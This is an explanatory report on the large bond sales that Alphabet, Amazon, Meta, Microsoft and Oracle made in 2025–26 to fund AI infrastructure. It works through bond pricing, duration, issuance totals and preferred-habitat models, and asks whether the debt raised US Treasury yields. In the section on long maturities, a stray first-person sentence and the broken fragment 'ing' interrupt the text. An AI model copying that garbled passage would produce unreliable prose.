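# AI Company Borrowing, US Treasury Yields and the Supply of Capital in Late 2026

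## What was being asked about AI borrowing in November 2026?

Hyperscalers are the companies that build and run the largest data centres: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For years the big technology companies had plenty of cash and little need to borrow, but in 2025 and 2026 they sold bonds on a large scale to fund building for artificial intelligence. Many of the bonds had decades to run. The buyers were insurers, pension funds and other investors who also lend to the US government by buying its bonds (Treasuries). During 2026 the Treasury yield, the annual return a buyer earns on government debt at its current price, rose to levels last seen in 2002. Investors and officials began to ask whether the companies' borrowing was making the government's borrowing more expensive.

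On 17 November, Risk.net, a trade publication about financial risk, published a feature titled *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026). According to its summary line, insurers and pension funds are turning to the technology giants' debt, and experts are divided over how this affects interest rates. Risk.net indexed the feature under hedging and credit spreads as well as US Treasuries.

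Five days earlier, Waters (2026) asked whether investors can supply the money for the next phase of building. The question appeared in *هل تملك الأسواق السيولة الكافية لتمويل طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Do markets have enough liquidity to finance the AI boom?"), a Financial Times column that the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic. Waters weighed the companies' growing dependence on outside finance against the fast-rising revenue that could pay for much of the construction.

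The two questions are related. Investors can usually find more money for a borrower who offers a higher return, so whether there is "enough" money depends on the yield. Higher yields on company bonds may then raise yields on other investments.

Neither question was new in November. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, had said in September that "the competition for capital is real", and *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the remark alongside the $121 billion of bonds that hyperscalers sold in 2025. The research firm Yardeni Research went further in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition*, calling the effect a classic case of crowding out, a term economists normally use for government borrowing that pushes private borrowers aside. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping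 the Treasury curve* (2026) said that company bonds add to the pressure on long-term yields, but that government deficits and inflation matter more. On the supply of money, *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) raised the possibility that credit will determine how fast the whole build-out proceeds. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit, meaning bonds that rating agencies judge to carry a low risk of default, at the asset manager Invesco. TwentyFour and Invesco both manage bond portfolios, so they have a financial interest in the answers.

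### Prices, yields and the other terms

A bond is a loan that investors can resell. The borrower has promised fixed payments, so when buyers want a higher return, the price has to fall.

Suppose the Treasury sells a ten-year bond for $1,000. It pays $40 a year and returns the $1,000 at the end, so a buyer at that price earns 4%. If investors later require 5%, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old bond. To find what they will pay, divide each payment by 1.05 once for every year of waiting, and add up the results:

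40/1.05 + 40/1.05² + … + 1,040/1.05¹⁰ ≈ 923

An investor who buys the bond at $923 earns 5% a year from the yearly $40 and the $77 gain at the end. (Real Treasuries pay interest twice a year, which changes the price by less than a dollar.) The investor who bought at $1,000 has lost $77 on paper. The Treasury's payments on that bond stay the same, but it must offer $50 a year on the next one. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so the rise from 4% to 5% was 100 basis points.

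*Maturity* is the time until the borrower repays the principal. Long bonds lose more value when yields rise because the holder receives the old, lower payments for longer. A 30-year bond with the same $40 payment would fall to about $846, about twice the ten-year bond's loss. *Duration* measures this sensitivity as roughly the percentage loss for a one-point rise in yields, which is about 8 for the ten-year bond and a little over 15 for the 30-year. Analysts who compare company bonds with government bonds often convert both into *ten-year equivalents*, the amount of ten-year Treasuries that would carry the same interest-rate risk. In this example, $1 billion of 30-year bonds is about $2 billion in ten-year equivalents.

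Some investors seek out duration. Insurance companies owe money far into the future, so they want assets that pay out on a similar schedule. Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* names them among the buyers of duration.

A company can go bankrupt, so its bond has to pay more than a Treasury of similar maturity. The difference in yield is the *credit spread*. In other currencies, the spread is measured against government bonds in that currency. Alphabet, for example, sold a 100-year sterling bond at 120 basis points above UK government bonds, known as gilts, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. A company therefore pays the government yield plus a spread, and the two can move separately.

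Axios reported that Treasury yields had risen much more than credit spreads in 2026, which Yardeni read as evidence for crowding out. But inflation or government deficits could have produced the same pattern by pushing up all yields at once. Spreads have also widened for AI borrowers. TwentyFour Asset Management put the year's widening at around 30 basis points, and MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) found that spreads on many hyperscaler bonds were gradually rising towards ordinary investment-grade levels. The widening matters because, as MSCI points out, company debt raises Treasury yields most when investors treat the two as close substitutes.

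A long-term yield has two parts. For a ten-year Treasury, the first is the average short-term rate that investors expect over the decade, because they could instead buy a short-term Treasury and keep renewing it. The second is the *term premium*, the extra yield they require for committing to one long bond. Economists estimate the split with models because they can't observe it directly.

AI could raise either part of the yield. A large supply of long-term company bonds would mainly raise the term premium. A building boom can also raise expectations for growth and for the level at which short-term rates will settle. Reuters' *Yields fall after US 10-year hits highest since 2002* (2026) listed this, along with soaring energy costs, among the reasons yields were rising around the world. The effect on expectations would exist even if the hyperscalers paid for every data centre in cash.

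Part of an ordinary bond's yield only makes up for inflation. The Treasury also sells inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and their yield is called the *real yield*. The Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) listed the ordinary ten-year yield at 4.63% and the real one at 2.40% on 4 August 2026. The gap of 2.23 percentage points is roughly the inflation that investors expected. Fear of higher inflation would tend to widen that gap, while stronger competition for capital should raise the real yield.

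Finally, issuance can be measured *gross* or *net*. A company that sells $10 billion of bonds and repays $6 billion of old ones has issued $10 billion gross and $4 billion net. The large figures in the news are usually gross, including the SIFMA figure reported by Axios of about $1.36 trillion of US investment-grade company bonds in the first seven months of 2026, up about 27% on the year before. Only net issuance adds to the total that investors have to hold. By that measure the government was still the larger issuer, and *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) reproduced a chart from the Financial Times blog FT Alphaville in which the Treasury market was outgrowing the corporate one. However, net figures don't capture changes in duration. If a company repays a five-year note and sells a 40-year bond of the same size, its net issuance is zero, but investors are left holding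 much more duration.

### Why Treasury yields reach mortgages and company loans

The FRED Blog's *How are benchmark borrowing costs measured?* explains that investors use Treasury yields as the baseline for pricing riskier loans because the US government has not failed to pay its Treasury debts. A bank or fund considering a mortgage could buy a Treasury with the same money, so it will lend to the household only at a higher rate. If the Treasury yield rises by a percentage point, the mortgage rate has to rise by about a point too, even if the lender's opinion of the household has not changed.

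The ten-year yield is the usual guide for US mortgage rates. Many of these loans have 30-year terms, but most borrowers move or refinance long before then. Revell (2026), in *Bond yields are hovering near multi-year highs*, added car loans, credit cards and student loans to the list of affected borrowing.

The hyperscalers pay the higher base rate too. A company that borrows at one percentage point over the ten-year Treasury yield would have paid about 5.2% on the first trading day of 2026 and about 6.0% on 4 December, even if its own credit had not changed.

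### Two meanings of "liquidity"

People in this debate use "liquidity" to mean two different things. *Funding capacity* is how much new debt and equity investors are able and willing to buy at a given price. *Market liquidity* is how easily holders can trade existing securities without moving their price. Waters uses "liquidity" in his headline mainly to mean funding capacity. He worries about whether investors will put up the money to build, and says little about how easily they could resell the bonds.

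A borrower can find plenty of funding even if its bonds rarely trade, and the reverse is also possible. A pension fund that owes money in the 2060s, for example, may be glad to buy a 40-year company bond and never sell it. Alphabet's 100-year bond, the first from a technology company since 1997, drew £9.5 billion of orders for £1 billion of debt. Treasuries in late September were closer to the opposite case. They are among the most heavily traded securities in the world, but few investors wanted to own more of them at that price. In The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026), Michael Cloherty of CIBC Capital Markets said that "we have yet to see the big value buyer up here".

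ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS disputes the idea that data centres draw on a fixed pool of savings, leaving less for the government. Banks create deposits when they lend, and investors can rearrange what they own. On this account, the limit may be how much more duration investors are willing to take on at a particular yield. This seems a better way to frame the funding question than asking whether the money exists.

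Officials have also blurred the two meanings. On 19 August the Treasury announced that it would at least double its "liquidity-support" buybacks of bonds with 10 to 30 years to run, and the 30-year yield dropped by as much as 9 basis points, according to *Treasury Boosts Long-Term Bond Buybacks* (Gabriel, 2026). Buybacks help market liquidity because the Treasury purchases its own outstanding bonds, which gives holders of seldom-traded issues a ready buyer. But Fortune (2026) described the purpose as lowering the ten-year yield and mortgage costs, which are what the government and households pay to borrow. If that was the aim, the relief was brief, since the ten-year yield was back at 4.73% two days after the announcement.

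### Treasury yields in 2026

The table below shows how far yields moved. The January figures come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and YCharts' *30 Year Treasury Rate*, and the August figures come from Wealth Professional's *Bond vigilantes stir as US 30-year yields climb to their highest mark*. The October figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields touch multi-year highs* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury’s 10-Year and 30-Year Yields Fall 9 Basis Points* (2026). The December figure comes from InfoQuest's *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย* (2026).

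| Date in 2026 | 10-year yield | 30-year yield | Type of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 4.19% | 4.86% | Official daily rate |
| 18 August | 4.748% | 5.333% | High during trading |
| 7 October | 5.368% | above 5.67% | High during trading |
| 15 October | 5.10% | 5.48% | Official daily rate |
| 4 December | 5.036% | 5.386% | During trading |

The official Treasury yields are estimates. Each afternoon, the department fits a curve to price quotations for recently auctioned bonds and reads off the yield at exactly ten or 30 years, according to U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026). The official rates can differ by a few basis points from the highs that yields reach during the day. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* lists an official 30-year rate of 5.31% for 17 August.

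The 30-year yield's August peak alarmed the Treasury because the yield had not been so high since 2007, but it was not the peak of the year. The ten-year yield had its biggest quarterly rise this century in the three months to September, Reuters reported, and peaked on 7 October. It then eased, but by 1 December it was climbing back over 5%. *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (Once, 2026) linked that rise to stronger jobs data and a rebound in shares. Three days later, yields fell a little because of a report that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of 92,000. Analysts still expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate the following week.

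From January to 4 December the ten-year yield rose by about 85 basis points and the 30-year yield by about 53. Between 4 August and 1 October the two-year yield, which mostly follows expectations for the Federal Reserve's rate, rose from 4.20% to about 4.81%, nearly the same rise as the ten-year's over those weeks. These moves don't fit well with the view that hyperscalers caused most of the increase. Hyperscalers sell an unusually large share of their debt at long maturities, so one would expect their borrowing to raise the 30-year yield more than the ten-year.

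## How much have the hyperscalers borrowed, and why?

Between 2020 and 2024 the five hyperscalers sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year, and in 2025 they sold $121 billion. Both figures are Bank of America's, as reported by Roytburg. The companies passed the 2025 total well before the end of 2026. By the end of September they had sold about $160 billion of dollar bonds, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). (AMRO is a research office that monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea.)

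Four of the five, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet, then borrowed another $50 billion from 29 October to 5 November, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). They also sold €15 billion of euro debt. Adding the $50 billion to AMRO's count gives about $210 billion of dollar borrowing by early November, seven and a half times the annual average for 2020–24. The total would be higher if any of the companies sold dollar bonds earlier in October.

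Forecasters did not expect this much borrowing. Bank of America raised its full-year forecast for hyperscaler bond sales by 25%, to $175 billion, after a very large Amazon sale in March (RTTNews, *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast*, 2026). By late summer, TwentyFour Asset Management's estimate was about $250 billion in dollar-denominated bonds alone, although that includes SpaceX, the rocket and AI company.

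### Why the totals for 2026 differ

Press reports and banks have given totals for 2026 that range from $160 billion to about $500 billion, mostly because they count different things. *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) reported roughly $194 billion for four companies in early August, when Alphabet was about to sell another $25 billion. Adding that sale gives the total in Insider Monkey's headline, *Big Tech Issued About $220 Billion of Bonds*. 财闻's *AI算力烧钱不止！六大科技巨头年内发债规模已达2440亿美元* (2026) had already reported $244 billion in July because it counted six companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. The $500 billion figure, from The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), is for the whole technology sector.

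| Total | Who borrowed | Currencies | Period in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $160bn | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Dollars only | January to September | AMRO, in Newsroom America |
| Over $180bn | The same five and SpaceX | Dollars only | To late summer | TwentyFour Asset Management |
| About $219bn | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Probably all | To early August, with Alphabet's $25bn sale | Prior |
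| About $244bn | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and apparently SpaceX | Probably all | To mid-July | 财闻 |
| About $236bn | All AI-related borrowers worldwide | All | To the end of May | Morgan Stanley, in Roytburg |
| About $500bn | The technology sector | Not stated | January to September | The Straits Times |

Prior's figure is $219 billion of bonds sold by four companies by August, while AMRO's is only $160 billion sold by five companies by the end of September. Foreign currencies probably explain most of the gap. Bank of America estimated that the share of the hyperscalers' bond funding raised in currencies other than the dollar had doubled to 30% in 2026, according to Metrobank's *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets*. If AMRO's $160 billion was the 70% raised in dollars, the companies had sold about $229 billion in all currencies, close to Prior's figure.

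The dollar-only count is better for studying Treasury yields, because euro bonds do not compete directly for investors who want dollar debt. The larger totals are more useful for judging whether the companies can raise enough money.

中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) gave a breakdown by company that fits the dollar count, with about $63 billion for Amazon, $45 billion for Alphabet and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle, or $158 billion altogether. The article appeared on 30 November, but its figures are so close to AMRO's that they probably leave out the autumn sales.

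All these totals are gross, but that matters less for the hyperscalers than for most borrowers because they have few old bonds to repay. Moltzen's list of bonds that Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet must repay in 2027 comes to about $15 billion, so nearly all the bonds they sell that year will add to the amount investors have to hold. *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the five companies had doubled their outstanding debt to $350 billion.

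The Federal Reserve uses a wider category, debt related to "advanced computing". Moltzen reports that the Fed estimated in November that such debt had grown from less than 6% of investment-grade issuance by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. More than $1.1 trillion of it was outstanding in October, but that amount built up over several years, so it shouldn't be compared with the totals in the table.

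### Why profitable companies need to borrow

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent more cash than its business brought in. This is possible because accountants spread the cost of a server or a building over the years it will be in use. Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment during the quarter, but only $8.4 billion of depreciation came off its profit.

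Cash is a better measure of whether a company can pay for its own construction. *Operating cash flow* is the cash the business brings in after paying its running costs. *Capital spending* is the money it spends on buildings and equipment, and *free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capital spending. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or run down its savings.

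The table below compares four of the companies. Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon's from *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026) and Meta's from *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026). Oracle's come from Moltzen, who does not say which period they cover. Amazon's capital spending and Meta's operating cash flow are calculated from the other two figures in the row.

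| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Amazon | Twelve months to September 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |
| Oracle | Not stated | $23.1bn | $28.5bn | −$5.4bn |

Amazon has by far the largest gap. Its operating cash flow grew by 29% over the year, but its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. A year earlier it had $14.8 billion of free cash flow. The gap is also growing, and Moltzen puts it at roughly $35 billion for the third quarter alone. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025.

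Alphabet's operating cash flow would have covered the quarter's construction if about $17.4 billion had not gone into working capital, which includes unsold inventory and bills that customers have yet to pay. Alphabet has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, and its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months.

But it would not cover what Alphabet plans to spend next. Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for 2026. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company expects capital spending of $300 billion in 2027, or $75 billion a quarter. Alphabet has been raising money before it needs it. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, more than four times its cash shortfall, and it bought back no stock.

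Meta's shortfall was small, but it had $10.6 billion of free cash flow in the same quarter a year earlier. It expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. In late summer, TwentyFour Asset Management described Microsoft as the only hyperscaler that had not yet sold long-term bonds to fund its 2026–27 spending, and predicted that it would. Microsoft then took part in the $50 billion week.

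The hyperscalers are borrowing to invest in AI developers as well as to build data centres. Amazon and Alphabet have promised more than $120 billion to AI developers, according to Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026), although about $85 billion of that depends on the developers reaching agreed milestones. RTTNews linked Amazon's large bond sale in March to its investment in OpenAI. A company could therefore slow its data centre construction and still need to borrow.

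TwentyFour doubts that higher interest rates would put the companies off borrowing. It compares borrowing costs of 5.5% to 7% with the average of 17.75% a year that the hyperscalers have earned on invested capital over 20 years. On those numbers, paying another half a point makes little difference. But the 17.75% comes largely from businesses like web search and software, which needed far less equipment, and new data centres may earn much less. Some of the companies also now pay more than TwentyFour's range. On notes sold in the autumn and due in 2046, Meta pays 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%, while Microsoft pays 6.15%. Still, none of them had stopped borrowing by November, which supports TwentyFour's view of how they behave, even if the returns turn out lower.

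### Why borrow for decades to buy chips?

Companies typically write off servers over about five or six years, but the dollar bonds that hyperscalers sold in the first nine months of 2026 had an average maturity of 16.5 years, weighted by size, according to AMRO. TwentyFour found that 41% of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2025 and 2026 had more than 15 years to run, compared with 16% for a broad index of US corporate bonds. Meta and Oracle have bonds maturing in 2066, and Amazon has one maturing in 2076.

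TwentyFour's explanation for debt of 30 to 50 years is that it matches the long life of data centres. That is true of the buildings and their power supply, but these are the smaller part of the cost. About 60% of Alphabet's planned spending in 2026 is for servers and 40% is for data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026).

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that 40%. If servers last six years and everything else lasts 30, the average life of what Alphabet buys is

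0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 30 = 15.6 years

This is close to AMRO's 16.5 years. But networking equipment also ages quickly. If it makes up half of the 40% and also lasts six years, the average life falls to 10.8 years. Matching can therefore justify some long bonds, but probably not as many as the companies have sold.

I think that's because matching is only part of the reason.

ing A long bond also spares the company from having to refinance at a bad moment. Suppose it buys $10 billion of chips with five-year notes. In year five it must find $10 billion to repay the notes, at about the time when it needs to replace the chips. If it sells a 40-year bond instead, it pays only interest until the 2060s, and it has more time if revenue from AI arrives late. The drawback is that it will owe the $10 billion long after it has scrapped the chips.

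The investor takes on the risk that the company avoids. TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* points out that the buyer of a five-year bond mainly has to judge the company's cash flow and its ability to refinance over the next few years. The buyer of a 40-year bond has to judge whether the company will still have a strong position decades from now, even though nobody knows yet who will end up with the profits from AI.

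Investors have mostly been willing to take that risk. In the spring, PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* (2026) attributed this to high Treasury yields, which had raised the total return on long company bonds, and to unusually low sales of 30-year bonds by other companies, which left room for the hyperscalers. According to TwentyFour, orders for a recent 30-year Alphabet bond were 4.6 times the amount for sale, compared with an average of about three times for US investment-grade bonds in 2026. Amazon's July deal was the exception and drew weak demand.

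### The 100-year bond and other foreign deals

Alphabet's £1 billion bond, which matures in 2126, is the extreme case of long borrowing, though the amount was small for Alphabet. TwentyFour says the company borrowed in Britain because few other markets have regular buyers for 100-year company debt.

A century is less different from 30 years than it sounds. At a yield of 6%, chosen here for illustration, the promise to repay £1 billion in 100 years is worth

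£1 billion / 1.06¹⁰⁰ ≈ £3 million

today. Almost all of the bond's value lies in its interest payments, and mostly in those of the first few decades. Its duration would be about 16.6, compared with 13.8 for a 30-year bond at the same yield. An investor in the century bond therefore takes on only about a fifth more interest-rate risk, but has to trust Alphabet for 70 years longer.

Amazon's first euro debt sale, in March, raised €14.5 billion, a record for a company in that market, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026). The sale seems to have been part of the $54 billion that Amazon raised in several currencies that month. Shreena Dasani, a trader at the asset manager Neuberger Berman, told Morningstar that the five largest technology companies sold more investment-grade euro debt in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous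 years combined. Alphabet also set a Swiss record with a sale of 3 billion francs and raised A$5.5 billion in its first Australian sale.

Morningstar's claim that borrowing in euros and converting the money to dollars is cheaper because euro interest rates are lower is only partly convincing. A company that needs dollars can use a *cross-currency swap*, in which it gives the euros to a bank in return for dollars. The bank then covers the euro interest while the company pays dollar interest. Suppose the safest borrowers pay 2.5% in euros and 4.5% in dollars, and the company pays one percentage point more in either currency. Its euro bond costs 3.5%, but the bank will charge for the two-point difference in rates, so the company ends up paying about 5.5% in dollars, the same as if it had borrowed in dollars to begin with.

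The company saves money only if European investors accept a smaller credit spread or the bank offers unusually good terms on the swap. Smaller spreads don't seem to be why Amazon borrowed in Europe. Sven Wagner, a portfolio manager at Swisscanto, told Morningstar that the spreads on Amazon's franc bonds were similar to those on its euro bonds and clearly above those on its dollar bonds. A company with large European sales can skip the swap and repay the debt from its euro revenue, but it then has less cash to bring back to the US.

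Access to more buyers is a better explanation. European insurers and pension funds also want long bonds from strong companies, and many of them held little hyperscaler debt. A JPMorgan banker told Metrobank that selling to them lets a company wait longer between dollar sales. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* interprets the same trend as a sign that the dollar market is becoming saturated. The two readings are compatible, since a company has little reason to space out its dollar sales unless it worries that demand from dollar buyers will weaken.

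### The autumn of 2026

The $50 billion week began just after Alphabet and Amazon published their results. On Monday 2 November, Oracle and 16 other companies offered bonds in the US investment-grade market, the most on any day since September, according to 金融界's *科技巨头继续密集“借钱”投AI* (2026). Oracle was raising a combined $20 billion or so from bonds and shares. That day Alphabet also returned to the European bond market to raise €6 billion, and Meta was preparing to sell at least $20 billion of bonds in several currencies. Later in the month Alphabet borrowed another C$6 billion (US$4.19 billion) in four parts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026).

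Amazon instead arranged an $80 billion credit line, the largest item in the more than $131 billion of fundraising plans that four hyperscalers disclosed within a week, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). A credit line lets a company borrow from its banks later. It becomes debt only when Amazon draws on it, and even then it isn't counted in bond totals.

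## How could company borrowing raise Treasury yields?

The simplest explanation assumes that investors have a fixed sum of money. "Capital flowing into corporate bonds is capital not flowing into Treasuries," according to a comment in Ma's *AI hyperscalers issuing a flood of bonds are 'reverse crowding out' the Treasury* (2026), so the government has to offer a higher yield to attract some of it back. This doesn't explain why a 40-year bond should affect yields more than a two-year note of the same size, or how a company could push up Treasury yields without selling any bonds.

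Economists and bank analysts have described six specific ways that company borrowing could raise Treasury yields. In four of them, investors end up holding more interest-rate risk. The other two begin with the construction that the debt pays for.

### More interest-rate risk to hold

Investors have to hold every new 30-year company bond, and they lose money on it if yields rise. If they already hold as much of that risk as they want, they will take on more only for a higher return. A 30-year Treasury carries much the same interest-rate risk, so they will want a higher return on that too. Most of the professional argument about AI debt is about this route, called *duration supply*.

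*A Preferred-Habitat Model of the Term Structure of Interest Rates* (Vayanos and Vila, 2021) explains how this happens in a market with two kinds of investor. *Preferred-habitat* investors want a particular maturity. Pension funds, for example, want long bonds, while money-market funds must hold short ones. *Arbitrageurs* will buy any maturity if it pays enough.

Without arbitrageurs, each maturity would be a separate market, and a 20-year bond could yield far more than a 21-year one. Arbitrageurs close most of such gaps by buying the cheap bond and selling the expensive one. When long-term yields are well above the short-term rate, they borrow at the short-term rate and buy long bonds. They lose money on this trade if the short-term rate rises, so they stop buying while there is still some profit left in it. That remaining profit is their pay for bearing the risk. For any one bond it is

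extra return = A × a × σ² × D

Here A measures how sharply the bond's price falls when the short-term rate rises, a is the arbitrageurs' aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the short-term rate. D is the total interest-rate risk in everything the arbitrageurs own. The extra return is what they expect to earn above the short-term rate, and its average over the bond's life is roughly the term premium.

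New long-term debt adds to the interest-rate risk that arbitrageurs hold. Suppose the extra return on a ten-year Treasury is 0.60 percentage points, and company bond sales leave arbitrageurs with 5% more of this risk. If nothing else changes, the extra return rises to 0.63 percentage points, an increase of 3 basis points.

If there were no new bonds but the short-term rate became a fifth more volatile, its variance, which is volatility squared, would rise by 44%, and the extra return would go from 0.60 to about 0.86 percentage points. So in a year of war and energy shortages, the term premium could rise a lot even without hyperscaler borrowing. The two causes also multiply each other. After the rise in volatility, the same 5% of additional risk would add a little over 4 basis points instead of 3.

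A is largest for the longest bonds, so a rise in D affects their yields the most. In the simplest version of the model, the effect of new debt depends only on how much interest-rate risk it adds, whatever its maturity. For example, if investors want more short bonds and fewer long ones, even short-term yields can rise, because arbitrageurs have to take over the riskier long bonds. Vayanos and Vila also present a version in which investors' demand fluctuates unpredictably. Arbitrageurs then also face the risk that demand for their long bonds will fall, and the effects are more concentrated near the maturities where supply or demand changes. This version seems closer to what traders describe. In it, heavy issuance of 40-year company bonds should mostly affect long-term yields.

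The same mechanism worked in reverse in Britain after a 2004 reform made pension funds value their future payments using long-term bond yields. The funds bought large quantities of long bonds to protect themselves, and at one point the 30-year yield was 0.80 percentage points below the ten-year yield. This could happen without any change in the long-term outlook for the British economy.

This effect is real but may be small. Vayanos and Vila fitted the model to US data and estimated that when a central bank buys bonds worth 12% of GDP, the ten-year yield falls by 25 to 30 basis points, or by about 10 more if the purchases are concentrated in long bonds. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so 12% of it is more than 20 times the $160 billion of dollar bonds that hyperscalers sold in the first nine months of 2026. Applying the estimate to those sales in proportion gives a rise of only 1 or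 2 basis points. This is a rough extrapolation, and it leaves out the bonds that companies are expected to sell in 2027 and after, which investors may already be taking into account.

### Why a company bond matters for Treasuries

The model includes only government bonds. Vayanos and Vila point out that investors could also have habitats by type of issuer, because Treasuries are safer and more widely accepted as collateral. If the buyers of company bonds never considered buying anything else, Amazon could sell them as many bonds as they would take without affecting Treasury yields.

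Many investors hold both Treasuries and company bonds. An insurer that needs a 30-year asset may buy Amazon's bond instead of a Treasury, which leaves the Treasury for someone else to hold. MSCI also mentions investors who follow an aggregate bond index, which contains government and company bonds in proportion to the amounts outstanding. When a large company bond enters the index, a fund that tracks it has to buy some of that bond and sell a little of everything else, including Treasuries.

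Evidence from Treasuries and foreign government bonds suggests that such links between markets are strong enough to move prices. The US Treasury stopped auctioning 30-year bonds between 2002 and 2006, and *Prone to Contagion* (Duarte and Umar, 2025) used the gap as a natural experiment. The smaller supply lowered yields on both Treasuries and foreign government bonds. The effect on foreign bonds was stronger for countries whose short-term interest rates moved closely with US rates. US company bonds and Treasuries depend on the same short-term rate, so by this logic the link between them should be close. But the comparison isn't exact, because company bonds are more likely to default than the government bonds of rich countries.

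Demand for bonds can change at the same time as supply. *Treasury Auctions and Long-Term Bond Yields* (Somogyi, Wallen and Xu, 2025) reports that long-term government debt in the ten main currencies grew from $2.8 trillion to $18.7 trillion between 1994 and 2021. The increase in supply alone would have raised yields, but they fell by about 5 percentage points over the same period because demand for long-term bonds grew even more.

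### Converting hyperscaler debt into ten-year equivalents

The hyperscalers' $160 billion of dollar bonds had an average maturity of 16.5 years. To convert them into ten-year equivalents, treat them as a single bond that yields 5.5%, sells at its face value and pays interest once a year. The duration of such a bond is

(1 − 1.055⁻¹⁶·⁵) / 0.055 ≈ 10.7

and that of a ten-year Treasury yielding 4.6% is

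(1 − 1.046⁻¹⁰) / 0.046 ≈ 7.9

The company debt therefore has about 1.35 times as much interest-rate risk per dollar:

$160 billion × 10.7 / 7.9 ≈ $215 billion

If all yields rose by one basis point, the owners of the $160 billion would lose about $170 million. Owners of about $215 billion of ten-year Treasuries would lose the same amount. Using yields of 6% and 5%, which is closer to the market in December, gives $213 billion, so the choice of yields makes little difference.

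Using the average maturity of 16.5 years overstates the result somewhat, because hyperscalers sell bonds with a range of maturities and duration grows more slowly than maturity, as Alphabet's 100-year bond showed. Amazon's deal in July had eight parts running from three to 40 years, according to Fortune's *Amazon's $25 billion surprise bond sale dangled extra yield to lure in buyers* (2026). At a yield of 5.5%, a 20-year bond has a duration of about 12 and a 40-year bond only about 16.

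If the companies had split the $160 billion equally among bonds of 3, 5, 7, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, the average maturity would still be about 16.4 years, but the total would be around $180 billion in ten-year equivalents.

In February, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas did a similar conversion for a larger group of borrowers in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*. They started from Wall Street forecasts of about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026 and calculated that these could add as much as $360 billion in ten-year equivalents, or about an eighth of the duration that the Treasury's own sales would supply. At the same ratio of 1.2, the hyperscalers' $160 billion would become $192 billion, which is between the two estimates above. By June, Ramaswamy had raised the estimate to roughly 15% of Treasury issuance,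 according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026).

### Selling Treasuries around a bond sale

A company that plans to borrow next month doesn't know what yield it will pay. It can protect itself by selling Treasuries *short*, which means borrowing them, selling them now and buying them back later. If yields rise in the meantime, Treasury prices fall and the company profits from the trade.

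For example, a company might plan to sell $10 billion of 30-year bonds and first short $5 billion of 30-year Treasuries. If yields then rise by 20 basis points, the company will pay an extra $20 million a year in interest for 30 years, which is worth about $300 million today. It earns about $150 million on the short position, which covers half of the extra interest.

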